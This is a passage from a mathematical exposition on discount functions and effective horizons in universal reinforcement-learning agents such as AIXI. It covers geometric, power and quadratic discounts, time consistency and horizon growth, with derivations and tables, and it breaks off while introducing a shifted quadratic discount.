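# Effective horizons and growing-horizon discounting in universal agents

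## The idealized agent and why its rewards are discounted

A universal agent is a mathematical model of a learner that can cope with any environment a computer program could simulate. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called the reward. Nobody can build a universal agent, because no algorithm computes its choices exactly. Theorists use it to work out what an ideal learner would do and what it could not do.

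Such an agent may run forever, so its definition must specify how much a reward counts depending on when it arrives. A discount function does this by giving each time step a weight. The usual choice, the geometric discount, makes the agent look equally far ahead at every age. Under some other discounts, the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. This helps it learn in environments where it can recover from mistakes, but rules out certain guarantees over the class of all computable environments.

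### The interaction loop

In the model, an agent and an environment take turns. At time step k, the agent chooses an action a_k, and the environment returns an observation o_k and a reward r_k between 0 and 1. Steps are counted from when the agent starts, so k is also the agent's age. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and data packets sent over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

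A history is the full list of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy maps every possible history, including those that never occur, to a probability distribution over the agent's next action. An environment maps a history and an action to a probability distribution over the next observation and reward.

Most work in reinforcement learning assumes a Markov decision process, in which the latest observation and action are enough to predict what comes next. The universal setting drops that assumption. The next reward may depend on a much earlier action, parts of the environment may stay hidden, and there may be traps that no later action can undo. Restricting rewards to the interval from 0 to 1 loses little generality, since shifting and rescaling bounded rewards to fit doesn't change which policies are best.

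A policy is optimal in an environment if, after every history, no other policy has a higher expected value, where value is some way of adding up future rewards. Value has to include more than the next reward. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) describes an environment of successive chess games, with one move per time step and a reward of 1 for each win. An agent that cared only about the next reward would play very badly, and it would still play badly if the designer refined the reward by counting pieces. If the environment is known and the agent's lifetime is finite, the agent can find the optimal action by working back through a tree of possible futures from the last step to the present, alternately averaging over possible percepts and maximizing over possible actions.

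AIXI, the best-known universal agent, extends this calculation to an unknown environment. Marcus Hutter introduced it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). AIXI considers every computable environment ν and gives it the weight 2^(-K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. The weighted sum of the environments' probabilities is the mixture ξ, and AIXI takes the actions that maximize expected reward under ξ. It learns by Bayes' rule, which after each percept raises the weight of the environments that gave that percept a high probability and lowers the weight of the rest. A deterministic environment that predicted a different percept gets weight zero. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) stresses that AIXI and its relatives are meant as models of rational behaviour,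 not as efficient algorithms.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the Kraft inequality

The function K in those weights is prefix Kolmogorov complexity. For a fixed universal Turing machine, which can run every program, K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the machine print x and halt. Choosing a different universal machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. "Prefix" means that no valid program may be the beginning of another.

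That condition yields the Kraft inequality:

Σ_x 2^(-K(x)) ≤ 1

*Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) proves in a few lines that the weights 2^(-ℓ) of the shortest programs, where ℓ is a program's length, sum to at most 1. An endless sequence of fair coin flips, written as zeros and ones, begins with a particular program of length ℓ with probability 2^(-ℓ). Because no program is the beginning of another, a sequence can begin with at most one of the shortest programs, so these probabilities sum to at most 1. For example, the four programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which sum to 1. The proof depends on the prefix condition. If every string could serve as its own description, the 2^n strings of length n would each have weight 2^(-n), so every length would contribute 1 and the sum over all lengths would be infinite.

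Numbers also have a complexity, which has little to do with their size. For example, 2^(2^16), or 2^65,536, has 19,729 decimal digits, yet a program needs only a few symbols to express it. If those take, say, a hundred bits on the chosen machine, the number has weight 2^(-100) or more. Most numbers of similar size have no such shortcut. There are 2^65,536 numbers with exactly 65,537 binary digits, and fewer than 2^65,526 programs shorter than 65,526 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of these numbers can have a complexity below 65,526 bits. Their complexity isn't much higher than that either. Hutter's *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* quotes the bound K(n) ≤ log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n plus a constant, which gives at most about 65,568 bits plus the constant. A typical number of this length thus has a weight near 2^(-65,536), which is smaller than the weight of 2^65,536 by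 a factor with more than 19,000 digits.

For AIXI, the Kraft inequality keeps the total weight of all environments at or below 1. The inequality also holds for a sum over time steps, and Hutter later used this to derive the universal discount, a discount function based on Kolmogorov complexity K.

### Four ways of adding up rewards that go wrong

AIXI has very few adjustable parts. One is the agent's lifespan, or more generally how far ahead it looks at each step. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, also from 2000, Hutter called this the model's only significant arbitrariness, but Leike showed that an unlucky choice of the universal machine can also make AIXI misbehave drastically. Even with a perfect machine, we would still have to decide how far ahead the agent should look.

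The simplest rule, adding up all rewards over an infinite future, cannot rank some agents. An agent that receives 1 at every step and one that receives 1/2 at every step both have an infinite total.

A fixed lifetime m removes the infinity, because the agent can maximize the sum or the average of r_1 to r_m. But *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) points out that the lifetime is often unknown in advance, because how long people are willing to run a system depends on how well it performs. In some environments a rough guess is good enough. If the environment splits into independent episodes of at most l steps, like a series of short games, every agent that looks at least l steps ahead behaves identically, so the exact lifetime doesn't matter. In other environments, one could pick an enormous number with a short description, such as 2^(2^16), which Hutter suggested in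 2000. He was unsure whether the choice would prove marginal or become a central topic for universal agents.

An example from the 2006 paper shows how an enormous lifetime can make an agent delay its reward. The agent has two actions, a and b, and receives nothing as long as it plays a. When it first plays b, at step k, it receives a single reward of (k-1)/k and nothing afterwards. Switching to b at step 2 earns 1/2, at step 10 it earns 0.9, and at step 100 it earns 0.99. An agent with lifetime m does best to switch at step m. With m = 2^65,536, it would play a for longer than any physical process could last, to gain less than 0.01 over switching at step 100.

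Taking the lifetime to infinity, seemingly the least arbitrary choice, pushes the best moment to switch ever later, and the limiting policy plays a at every step. This agent earns nothing, although it could have had a reward arbitrarily close to 1. The infinite average does not rule this policy out, because a single reward averages to zero over infinitely many steps whenever it arrives. If switching at step k instead gives a reward of (k-1)/k at every step from then on, the long-run average is (k-1)/k. Waiting one more step always raises it, so no optimal policy exists. The running average may also fail to converge. With one reward of 1, then two of 0, four of 1, eight of 0 and so on, it swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

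Another remedy is a moving window, where at each step the agent maximizes only the rewards of the next h steps. Chess programs do something similar when they search a limited number of moves ahead and estimate the worth of the final position. In the waiting example, take h = 2. At step k the agent can play b at once for (k-1)/k, or play a now and b next for k/(k+1), which is more. So it plays a. At step k+1 the same comparison makes it postpone again. The agent always plans to switch at the next step, but it never does. A longer window has the same problem, because the best plan is always to switch at the window's last step, and that step moves along with the agent. Lattimore and Hutter, in *Time Consistent Discounting*, found that some commonly used discount functions also make an agent revise its plans in this way, at times with very poor results.

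### The discounted value

What remains is to let rewards count for less the later they come, slowly enough that the future still matters and fast enough that the total stays finite. A discount function assigns a weight γ_k ≥ 0 to each time step k, and the weights must be summable, meaning that they add up to a finite number. Write Γ_k for the tail weight, the sum γ_k + γ_(k+1) + γ_(k+2) + … of all weights from step k onward. The value at step k is then

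V_k = (γ_k r_k + γ_(k+1) r_(k+1) + γ_(k+2) r_(k+2) + …) / Γ_k

If the policy or the environment involves chance, V_k is the expectation of this quantity, given the history so far. The geometric discount sets γ_k = γ^k for a fixed γ below 1. A fixed lifetime is also a special case, in which rewards have weight 1 up to step m and 0 afterwards, so V_1 is the average reward over the agent's life.

Discounting gives the waiting agent a reason to stop. At the start, switching at step k is worth γ_k (k-1)/k, up to the constant factor 1/Γ_1. Because the weights are summable, γ_k tends to zero and so does this product, which therefore reaches its maximum at a finite step. For the geometric discount with γ = 0.95, the products are 0.611 at step 4, 0.619 at step 5 and 0.613 at step 6, so the agent switches at step 5 and receives a reward of 0.8. If the reward instead continues for ever, the same argument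 holds with Γ_k in place of γ_k. Leike cites the general theorem behind this, that every environment has an optimal policy if rewards are bounded, there are finitely many actions and percepts, and the discount is summable.

Each discount weight belongs to an absolute time step, not to a delay from the present, so at step 4 the agent gives steps 5 and 6 the same relative weight as it did at step 1. A plan that was optimal when the agent made it therefore stays optimal as the agent carries it out.

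Dividing by Γ_k does not affect behaviour, because at any given step it scales the value of every policy by the same factor. It makes values comparable across ages. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the weighted sum cannot exceed Γ_k, and V_k also lies between 0 and 1. An agent that receives a constant reward c has value c at every step. Without the division, an agent with γ = 0.95 and a reward of 1 at every step would have a value of 19 at step 1 and about 0.12 at step 100, even though its situation is the same. The division matters for any claim that a learning agent comes to perform as well as an optimal one. Without it, the gap between their values would go to zero for every agent, including one that learns nothing, because the sums themselves go to zero.

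The normalized value also obeys a simple recursion:

V_k = (γ_k/Γ_k) · r_k + (Γ_(k+1)/Γ_k) · V_(k+1)

The coefficients on the present reward and tomorrow's value add up to 1, so today's value is a weighted average of the two. With a geometric discount at γ = 0.95, the present reward gets 5 per cent of the weight at every age. With a power discount such as γ_k = k^(-2), that share falls towards zero as the agent grows older. More of the weight then lies in the future, and the effective horizon gets longer, meaning that it takes a longer stretch of time to cover nearly all of the remaining weight.

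## Effective horizon: definitions and values for each discount

### Three measures of how far ahead an agent looks

At age k, the agent spreads a total weight of Γ_k over step k and all later steps. How far ahead it looks depends on how much of this weight we want to cover. The ε-effective horizon makes that choice explicit. For a number ε between 0 and 1,

H_k(ε) = the smallest h for which Γ_(k+h) ≤ ε · Γ_k

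Γ_(k+h) is the weight of step k+h and everything after it. The horizon therefore covers the h steps from k to k+h-1 and leaves at most a fraction ε of the weight for later. With ε = 0.05, it covers at least 95 per cent of the weight. This is Leike's definition, and it applies to all the calculations below. The agent still takes rewards beyond the horizon into account, but together they cannot change its value by more than ε.

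Hutter (2006) uses two related quantities. The half-horizon is the ε-effective horizon for ε = 1/2, the smallest number of steps that carry at least half of the remaining weight. The quasi-horizon, Γ_k/γ_k, does not depend on ε. It is the number of steps the remaining weight would last if every step used as much as the present one. For the geometric discount with γ = 0.95, the present reward has 5 per cent of the remaining weight, so the quasi-horizon is 20 steps. The half-horizon is 14 steps.

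Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define the horizon slightly differently. They fix a fraction p, which corresponds to 1-ε, and take the smallest h for which steps k through k+h carry more than p of the weight. This range covers h+1 steps. Leike's definition also allows the weight to equal 1-ε.

For γ = 0.95 and ε = 1/2, the remaining weight falls to 0.513 of its starting value after 13 steps and to 0.488 after 14. Both definitions therefore require 14 steps, but Lattimore and Hutter count one fewer, so their horizon is 13 and Leike's is 14. With the quadratic discount, the k steps from k to 2k-1 carry exactly half of the remaining weight, so Leike's horizon is k. Lattimore and Hutter need one more step to exceed half, but because they count one fewer, their horizon is also k. As long as all weights are positive, the two definitions never differ by more than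 one step, so they always agree on whether a horizon grows.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) use "effective horizon" in an unrelated sense, as a measure of how much lookahead is needed in an environment before simple random simulation can identify the best action.

### Policies that agree up to the horizon

The definition is useful because of an approximation lemma, which Leike credits to Lattimore. If two policies, given the same history up to step k, choose actions with the same probabilities at every step from k to k+H_k(ε)-1, then their values at step k differ by at most ε in every environment. This holds whatever the policies do afterwards.

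The proof splits each value into the part before step k+h and the part from there on. Up to step k+h-1, both policies act alike and face the same environment, so every sequence of actions, observations and rewards has the same probability under both. The expected rewards on these steps are therefore equal and cancel when we subtract one value from the other, leaving the difference between two expected discounted sums over the steps from k+h onward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so each sum lies between 0 and Γ_(k+h), and they differ by at most Γ_(k+h). After dividing by Γ_k, the difference is at most Γ_(k+h)/Γ_k, which is at most ε by the definition of the horizon.

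No better bound is possible in general. In an environment where one policy receives reward 1 at every step from k+h onward and the other receives 0, their values differ by exactly Γ_(k+h)/Γ_k.

The lemma also bounds how much an agent loses by planning only as far as its horizon. Suppose it picks the plan with the highest value when it counts only the rewards from k to k+h-1. Leaving out the later rewards lowers the value of any plan by at most ε. The best plan's value without those rewards is therefore within ε of its full value, and the chosen plan's is at least as high, so the chosen plan falls short of the best by at most ε. For γ = 0.95, a plan of 90 steps comes within 0.01 of the optimum, however long the environment runs. This bound is for an agent that keeps to its plan. Leike notes that a policy within ε of the optimum at the start need not be within ε of it later, and the lemma doesn't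 bound the total loss of an agent that makes a new short plan at every step.

The same arithmetic shows how a short horizon can make an agent miss a larger reward. Suppose an agent can receive 0.05 at every step, or go through 60 steps without reward and then receive 1 at every step forever. With γ = 0.95, the second option has a value of 0.95^60, or about 0.046, so the agent chooses the constant 0.05 at every age and never gets the higher reward. An agent of age k with the quadratic discount values the same option at k/(k+60), which is 0.14 at age 10 and 0.94 at age 1,000. Hutter observes that for every fixed horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. For example, a horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too short for chess.

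### Discount weights as chances of survival

The discount weight γ_k can also be read as the probability that an agent that may die at any step, whatever it does, is still alive at step k. This makes the quasi-horizon easier to picture. Dividing all weights by γ_1 makes the agent certain to be alive at step 1 and changes no normalized value. This reading requires weights that never increase with k, which is true of all the discounts in the two tables below but not of Hutter's universal discount 2^(-K(k)).

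An agent alive at step k is still alive at a later step j with probability γ_j/γ_k. Each step that it lives through adds 1 to its remaining lifetime, so the number of steps it can expect to live, including the present one, is

1 + γ_(k+1)/γ_k + γ_(k+2)/γ_k + … = Γ_k/γ_k

When γ_k is the probability that the agent survives to step k, its expected remaining life at that step is Γ_k/γ_k, the quasi-horizon. If the agent adds up its rewards until it dies, without discounting, its expected total at step k is the sum of γ_j r_j over all j ≥ k, divided by γ_k. The normalized value V_k divides the same sum by Γ_k, so it equals the expected total reward divided by the expected remaining life. A mortal agent that doesn't discount therefore ranks policies exactly as an immortal agent that discounts with the weights γ_j does.

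At step 1, the expected lifetime is Γ_1/γ_1, which is finite exactly when the weights are summable. An agent that is certain to die can still have an infinite expected lifetime. If its chance of being alive at step k is 1/k, that chance goes to zero, but the expected lifetime is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which diverges.

Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, mention this reading as a justification for the geometric discount, under which the agent dies with probability 1-γ at every step. With γ = 0.95, it can expect 20 more steps, no matter how many it has already survived. Under the quadratic discount, the agent survives from step k to step k+1 with probability k/(k+2), so its chance of dying is 2/(k+2), which is two in three at the first step, one in six at step 10 and one in 501 at step 1,000. Its expected lifetime at the start is two steps, but if it reaches step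 1,000, it can expect 1,001 more.

The death rate can fall in this way even if the agent never becomes sturdier. Suppose the chance of surviving each step is an unknown constant γ, with probability density 2(1-γ) on the interval from 0 to 1. The overall chance of being alive at step k is the average of γ^(k-1) under this density, which is 2/k - 2/(k+1) = 2/(k(k+1)). This is the quadratic discount, up to the constant factor 2. Each step the agent survives is evidence for a higher γ, so its expected remaining life increases.

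The half-horizon differs from the median remaining life. Under the quadratic discount, an agent aged 100 has roughly an even chance of living another 42 steps, but its half-horizon is 100 steps. The half-horizon is longer because the few agents that live for a very long time account for a large part of the expected remaining life.

### Deriving the horizon for each discount

For each discount, we find the tail weight Γ_k and solve Γ_(k+h) = ε · Γ_k for h. The horizon is h rounded up to a whole number of steps. When the sum that defines Γ_k has no simple closed form, we approximate it with an integral, which becomes more accurate as the agent's age k increases.

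With a **fixed lifetime** of m steps, the weights are 1 up to step m and 0 afterwards, so Γ_k = m-k+1, the number of steps left. Solving m-k-h+1 = ε(m-k+1) gives h = (1-ε)(m-k+1). The agent becomes more short-sighted with every step, and at step m it cares only about the present reward.

**The geometric discount.** Summing the geometric series gives Γ_k = γ^k/(1-γ), so Γ_(k+h)/Γ_k = γ^h. The age k has dropped out. Solving γ^h = ε gives

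h = ln(1/ε) / ln(1/γ)

For γ = 0.95, the solutions are 13.5, 58.4 and 89.8 for ε = 1/2, 0.05 and 0.01, so the horizons are 14, 59 and 90 steps at every age. The half-horizon is 69 steps for γ = 0.99 and 693 for γ = 0.999. Choosing γ therefore fixes the agent's time scale for its entire life. The introduction to Hutter's paper mistakenly inverts the half-horizon, giving it as roughly ln(1/γ), which would be 0.05 steps for γ = 0.95. The table later in the paper has the correct formula, ln 2/ln(1/γ).

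**A sub-geometric discount.** Leike's example is γ_k = e^(-√k)/√k, whose weights fall more slowly than any geometric discount but faster than any power of k. The integral of e^(-√x)/√x from k to infinity is 2e^(-√k), so Γ_(k+h)/Γ_k is about e^(√k-√(k+h)). Setting this equal to ε gives √(k+h) = √k + ln(1/ε), and squaring both sides gives

h ≈ 2√k · ln(1/ε) + (ln(1/ε))²

The horizon grows with the square root of age. Leike's table lists the first term without the factor 2, which the squaring produces.

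**The power discount.** For γ_k = k^(-α) with α above 1, the integral gives Γ_k ≈ k^(1-α)/(α-1). The ratio Γ_(k+h)/Γ_k is then about (k/(k+h))^(α-1), and setting it equal to ε gives

h ≈ k · (ε^(-1/(α-1)) - 1)

The horizon is proportional to the agent's age k for every exponent α, but the factor depends heavily on α. The half-horizon is about 0.41k for α = 3, 3k for α = 1.5 and 1,023k for α = 1.1.

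**The quadratic discount.** Here no approximation is necessary. The weight 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k - 1/(k+1), so when we add up the weights from step k onward, every term except the initial 1/k cancels against the next one, and Γ_k = 1/k. The ratio Γ_(k+h)/Γ_k is k/(k+h), which gives

h = k · (1/ε - 1)

The horizons are k steps for ε = 1/2, 19k for ε = 0.05 and 99k for ε = 0.01. The quasi-horizon is k+1.

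**A discount close to the edge of summability.** The weights γ_k = 1/(k ln²k), which start at step 2 because ln 1 is zero, fall only a little faster than 1/k, whose sum is infinite. The integral of 1/(x ln²x) from k to infinity is 1/ln k. Setting ln k/ln(k+h) equal to ε gives ln(k+h) = (1/ε) ln k, and therefore

h ≈ k^(1/ε) - k

The half-horizon grows roughly as the square of age, and the 0.05-horizon roughly as the twentieth power of age. The quasi-horizon grows much more slowly, as k ln k, where k is age. At age 1,000, the expected remaining life is about 6,900 steps, but half of it comes from times more than 998,000 steps ahead.

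**A discount with a shrinking horizon.** For γ_k = e^(-k²), each weight is so much smaller than the one before it that Γ_k is almost equal to γ_k. The ratio Γ_(k+h)/Γ_k is about e^(-(2kh+h²)), and solving for h gives

h ≈ √(k² + ln(1/ε)) - k

This is close to ln(1/ε)/(2k) once k is large. Since a horizon cannot be shorter than one step, the shrinking shows only when ε is tiny. For ε = 10^(-100), the horizon is 15 steps at age 1, 9 at age 10, 2 at age 100 and 1 at age 1,000. If the discount is read as a probability of survival, an agent that has reached age 10 has less than one chance in a billion of reaching age 11.

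| Discount | Weight γ_k | Tail weight Γ_k | ε-effective horizon, before rounding up | Quasi-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime m | 1 up to step m | m-k+1 | (1-ε)(m-k+1) | m-k+1 |
| Geometric | γ^k | γ^k/(1-γ) | ln(1/ε)/ln(1/γ) | 1/(1-γ) |
| Sub-geometric | e^(-√k)/√k | ≈ 2e^(-√k) | ≈ 2√k · ln(1/ε) + (ln(1/ε))² | ≈ 2√k |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k+1)) | 1/k | k(1/ε - 1) | k+1 |
| Power | k^(-α) | ≈ k^(1-α)/(α-1) | ≈ k(ε^(-1/(α-1)) - 1) | ≈ k/(α-1) |
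| Near the edge | 1/(k ln²k) | ≈ 1/ln k | ≈ k^(1/ε) - k | ≈ k ln k |
| Shrinking | e^(-k²) | ≈ e^(-k²) | ≈ √(k² + ln(1/ε)) - k | ≈ 1 |

The next table gives the horizons in steps at three ages. The values come from the sums, not the integrals, so the near-edge discount has a half-horizon of 81 at age 10 rather than 90.

| Discount | ε = 1/2, age 10 | age 100 | age 1,000 | ε = 0.05, age 10 | age 100 | age 1,000 |
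|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime, m = 1,000 | 496 | 451 | 1 | 942 | 856 | 1 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Sub-geometric | 5 | 15 | 45 | 28 | 69 | 199 |
| Quadratic | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 190 | 1,900 | 19,000 |
| Power, α = 1.5 | 29 | 299 | 2,999 | 3,794 | 39,701 | 398,801 |
| Near the edge, 1/(k ln²k) | 81 | 9,801 | 998,001 | ≈ 4 × 10^19 | ≈ 9 × 10^39 | ≈ 10^60 |
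| Shrinking, e^(-k²) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A growing horizon can still be short. At age 10, the sub-geometric agent has a shorter horizon than the geometric agent with γ = 0.95, and it catches up only at around age 100. By contrast, an agent of age 10 with the near-edge discount would need more than a thousand years to live through its 0.05-horizon, even at a billion steps per second.

### When the horizon grows without limit

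The horizon H_k(ε) tends to infinity for every ε exactly when γ_k/Γ_k, the present reward's share of the remaining weight, tends to zero, or equivalently when the quasi-horizon tends to infinity. We therefore don't have to calculate the horizon to find out whether it grows without limit.

This follows from a lemma of Hutter's about tail weights. Since γ_k = Γ_k - Γ_(k+1), the share of the remaining weight that step k uses up, γ_k/Γ_k, equals 1 - Γ_(k+1)/Γ_k. This share tends to zero exactly when Γ_(k+1)/Γ_k tends to 1. In that case, for any fixed n, Γ_(k+n)/Γ_k also tends to 1, because it is a product of n one-step ratios that each tend to 1. So for any ε below 1, there is an age after which more than a fraction ε of the weight always remains after n steps, and from then on the horizon is longer than n steps.

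Conversely, suppose the horizon tends to infinity for every ε. For any ε < 1, however close to 1, the horizon is eventually longer than one step, so one step leaves more than a fraction ε of the weight. The ratio Γ_(k+1)/Γ_k therefore tends to 1, and γ_k/Γ_k tends to 0.

For the geometric discount, the current step's share of the remaining discount weight is 1-γ at every age k, so the horizon never grows. The share is about 1/(2√k) for the sub-geometric discount, 1/(k+1) for the quadratic discount and about 1/(k ln k) for the discount near the edge of summability. All three shares tend to zero as k increases, so these horizons grow without bound. For e^(-k²), the share tends to 1, so the horizon shrinks to a single step.

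The condition must hold for every ε, because the half-horizon can tend to infinity while the horizon for another ε does not. One example is the quadratic discount, modified so that the remaining weight drops by an extra quarter at steps 4, 16, 64, 256 and so on. At age k, the next k/4 steps include at most one of these drops and leave at least 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.6 of the weight, so the half-horizon is longer than k/4 and tends to infinity. But at each drop, a single step uses up more than a quarter of the remaining weight, so the horizon for ε = 0.8 keeps returning to one step.

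This cannot happen if the weights never increase. Suppose that at step k the present reward has a share of at least c, and let j be 1/c rounded up. Each of the j steps before k has weight at least γ_k, so Γ_(k-j) is at least Γ_k + j·γ_k, which is at least 2Γ_k. The half-horizon at step k-j is therefore at most j. If the share is at least c at infinitely many steps, the half-horizon is at most j at infinitely many steps, so it cannot tend to infinity.

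A simpler test uses only the ratio of neighbouring weights. If γ_(k+1)/γ_k tends to 1, then the share γ_k/Γ_k tends to zero and the horizon grows. The test misses some growing horizons. In Hutter's counterexample, all steps in a block have the same weight, each block is twice as long as the last, and the weight falls by a factor of 4 from one block to the next. The ratio is 1/4 at every border, but the blocks get so long that γ_k/Γ_k still tends to zero and the horizon grows.

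Leike calls an effective horizon bounded if, for every ε, it never exceeds some fixed number of steps. This holds if, from some age on, each weight is at most λ times the previous one, for a fixed λ below 1. From that age on, the tail weight h steps later is at most λ^h times as large, so the horizon is no longer than that of the geometric discount with γ = λ. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results from the geometric discount to discounts of this kind, which include e^(-k²).

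Some discounts have horizons that neither stay bounded nor tend to infinity. Hutter constructs one by alternating stretches of geometric weights with stretches of 1/(k ln²k) weights, making each stretch long enough to outweigh the previous one. The resulting quasi-horizon is a tiny fraction of the agent's age at some ages and many times the agent's age at others.

### Weights by age and weights by delay

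"Power-law discounting" can refer to two kinds of discounting. In the power discount above, the weight of a reward depends on the agent's age when it receives the reward. In economics and psychology, the weight usually depends on the delay between now and the reward. The best-known example is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward at delay d the weight 1/(1+κd), where a larger κ makes the agent more impatient. These weights have an infinite sum, so Lattimore and Hutter suggest raising the denominator to a power β above 1.

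A discount that depends only on the delay has a constant horizon, whatever its shape. Write w_d for the weight at delay d. At every age, the agent gives the present step w_0, the next step w_1 and so on. The fraction of the weight that lies h or more steps ahead is

(w_h + w_(h+1) + …) / (w_0 + w_1 + …)

and the age k doesn't appear in it. With w_d = 1/((d+1)(d+2)), the quadratic discount turned into a function of delay, this fraction is 1/(h+1), so the horizons for ε = 1/2, 0.05 and 0.01 are 1, 19 and 99 steps at every age. The agent with the age-based quadratic discount has the same horizons at step 1, but by age 1,000 they have grown a thousandfold.

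Another drawback of weighting by delay is that preferences can reverse as time passes, as they did with the moving window of the previous section. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days they would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic weights with κ = 1 per day reproduce this reversal. From 30 days away, the weighted value of the $110 is 110/32 ≈ 3.4 and that of the $100 is 100/31 ≈ 3.2. After 30 days, the values are 110/2 = 55 and 100.

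Lattimore and Hutter prove which discounts avoid such reversals. They let an agent use a different list of weights at each age, and show that its plans stay consistent in every environment if and only if each list is proportional to the original one over the remaining steps. If the ratio between the weights of two future steps changed as the agent aged, one could build an environment where the agent chooses between a reward at one step and a reward at the other, sized so that its preference flips.

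If weights depend only on delay, consistent plans require them to be geometric. Steps j and j+1 have weights w_(j-1) and w_j when seen from step 1, and w_0 and w_1 when seen from step j. Consistency requires w_j/w_(j-1) to equal w_1/w_0 for every j, so the ratio between successive weights is constant. Strotz proved the corresponding result for continuous time in 1955. Since geometric discounting has a constant horizon, an agent with both consistent plans and a growing horizon must use weights that depend on its age.

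Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation*, simulated hyperbolic and power discounting with an agent that knew its environment. At any time, the agent could take a reward of 4 at once, or work towards a reward of 1,000 by choosing a different action for six steps. With hyperbolic weights, its behaviour did not change with age. It always went for the large reward when κ was below 1.8, and never did when κ was 1.8 or higher. At κ = 1.8, it planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then work towards the large one, but kept taking the small reward. With the power discount k^(-1.01), the agent took small rewards at first and later switched permanently to the large one.

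Lamont and colleagues attribute the switch to the growing horizon, but their numbers don't quite support that. The power discount with α = 1.01 has a half-horizon of about 10^30 times the agent's age, so the agent is extremely far-sighted even at step 1. If the large reward arrives at step 7, it counts for 1,000 × 7^(-1.01), or about 140, while seven small rewards together count for about 10. An exact planner would set out for the large reward at once. The simulated agent instead used Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of actions from randomly sampled futures, and searched only seven steps ahead. Its early preference for the small reward probably comes at least partly from the search. The same doubt applies to the hyperbolic agent at κ = 1.8, for which the large reward counts for about 85 at a delay of six steps and seven small ones for about 8.

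## Quadratic discounting: a horizon proportional to age

### A horizon without a chosen time-scale

With a fixed lifetime or a geometric discount, the designer has to choose a time-scale in advance. Hutter advocates weights near 1/k² because they avoid this choice by making the half-horizon equal to the agent's age.

This holds in any unit of time. Suppose a robot acts ten times per second. After an hour it has taken 36,000 steps, so its half-horizon is also 36,000 steps, or one hour. If it acted a thousand times per second, both numbers would be 3.6 million, and the half-horizon would still be one hour. With a geometric discount at γ = 0.95, the half-horizon is 14 steps, which last 1.4 seconds on the slow robot and 14 milliseconds on the fast one. To make the fast robot as far-sighted as the slow one, the designer would have to raise γ to about 0.9995.

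The quadratic discount has this property because its tail weight is 1/k, so multiplying the age by c divides the tail weight by c at every age. For a power discount k^(-α), the divisor is about c^(α-1), which is also independent of age. The argument therefore supports the whole family of power discounts, not α = 2 in particular. The half-horizon equals the agent's age only at α = 2, but one half is a convention. With ε = 0.05, the horizon equals the agent's age at an α of about 5.3. The designer still has to choose α, though it is a pure number and not a count of steps or seconds.

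Hutter's other argument for power discounts, which concerns average reward, is stronger than the claim about time-scales. Linear horizon growth also has a drawback. Lattimore and Hutter proved that under the quadratic discount no policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments.

### The youngest agent is the most impatient

A horizon equal to age is very short at the start of life. At step 1, the first ten steps have Γ_1 - Γ_11 = 1 - 1/11 = 10/11 of the total weight, or 91 per cent. Under the geometric discount with γ = 0.95, they have 1 - 0.95^10, or 40 per cent. The first reward alone receives half of the weight under the quadratic discount and 5 per cent under the geometric one. At step 1, the quadratic discount leaves more weight for the remote future than the geometric one only beyond the first 88 steps, where both have only about 1 per cent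 left.

In one version of the postponed-reward example, an agent that switches to b at step k earns (k-1)/k at that step and every later one. From step 1, switching at step k is worth Γ_k · (k-1)/k, which for the quadratic discount is (k-1)/k². This is 1/4 at step 2, 2/9 at step 3 and less at each later step. The quadratic agent therefore switches at step 2 and receives 1/2 at every step from then on. The geometric agent with γ = 0.95 waits until step 5, as it did for a single reward, and receives 0.8 at every step from then on.

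Early impatience does more damage when a choice is final. Suppose an agent chooses once between two options. The quick option gives a reward of 1 on each of the next ten steps and nothing afterwards. The patient option gives nothing for ten steps and 1 on every step after that. At age k, the quadratic agent values the patient option at k/(k+10). At age 1 that is 1/11, so the agent takes the quick option and earns nothing after the first ten steps. At age 100 it is 10/11, so the agent waits. The geometric agent values the patient option at 0.60 at every age, so it always waits.

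Investments follow the same pattern. Giving up a reward of 1 now to raise every later reward by δ is worthwhile at age k when δ exceeds γ_k/Γ_(k+1), which is 1/k under the quadratic discount. The quadratic agent is therefore least willing to give up reward for knowledge when it is young and knows least. At age 1 no possible gain is large enough, and at age 10 the gain must exceed 0.1. From age 20 on, the quadratic agent invests more readily than the geometric one, whose threshold is 1/19 at every age.

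The mature agent is still far-sighted. At age 1,000, its choices depend only on the relative weights of steps 1,000 and later, however small those weights are next to that of step 1. If the environment lets the agent recover from its early mistakes, being impatient in the first few dozen steps loses it little more than the rewards of those steps. In an environment with traps, it can lose all later reward. Hutter allows for traps, and studies arbitrary reward sequences partly because the real world contains irreversible events, such as losing an arm.

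### What counts as step 1

An obvious repair is to start the count later, as if the agent had already lived k0 steps at birth. The weights become

γ_k = 1/((k+k0)(k+k0+1))

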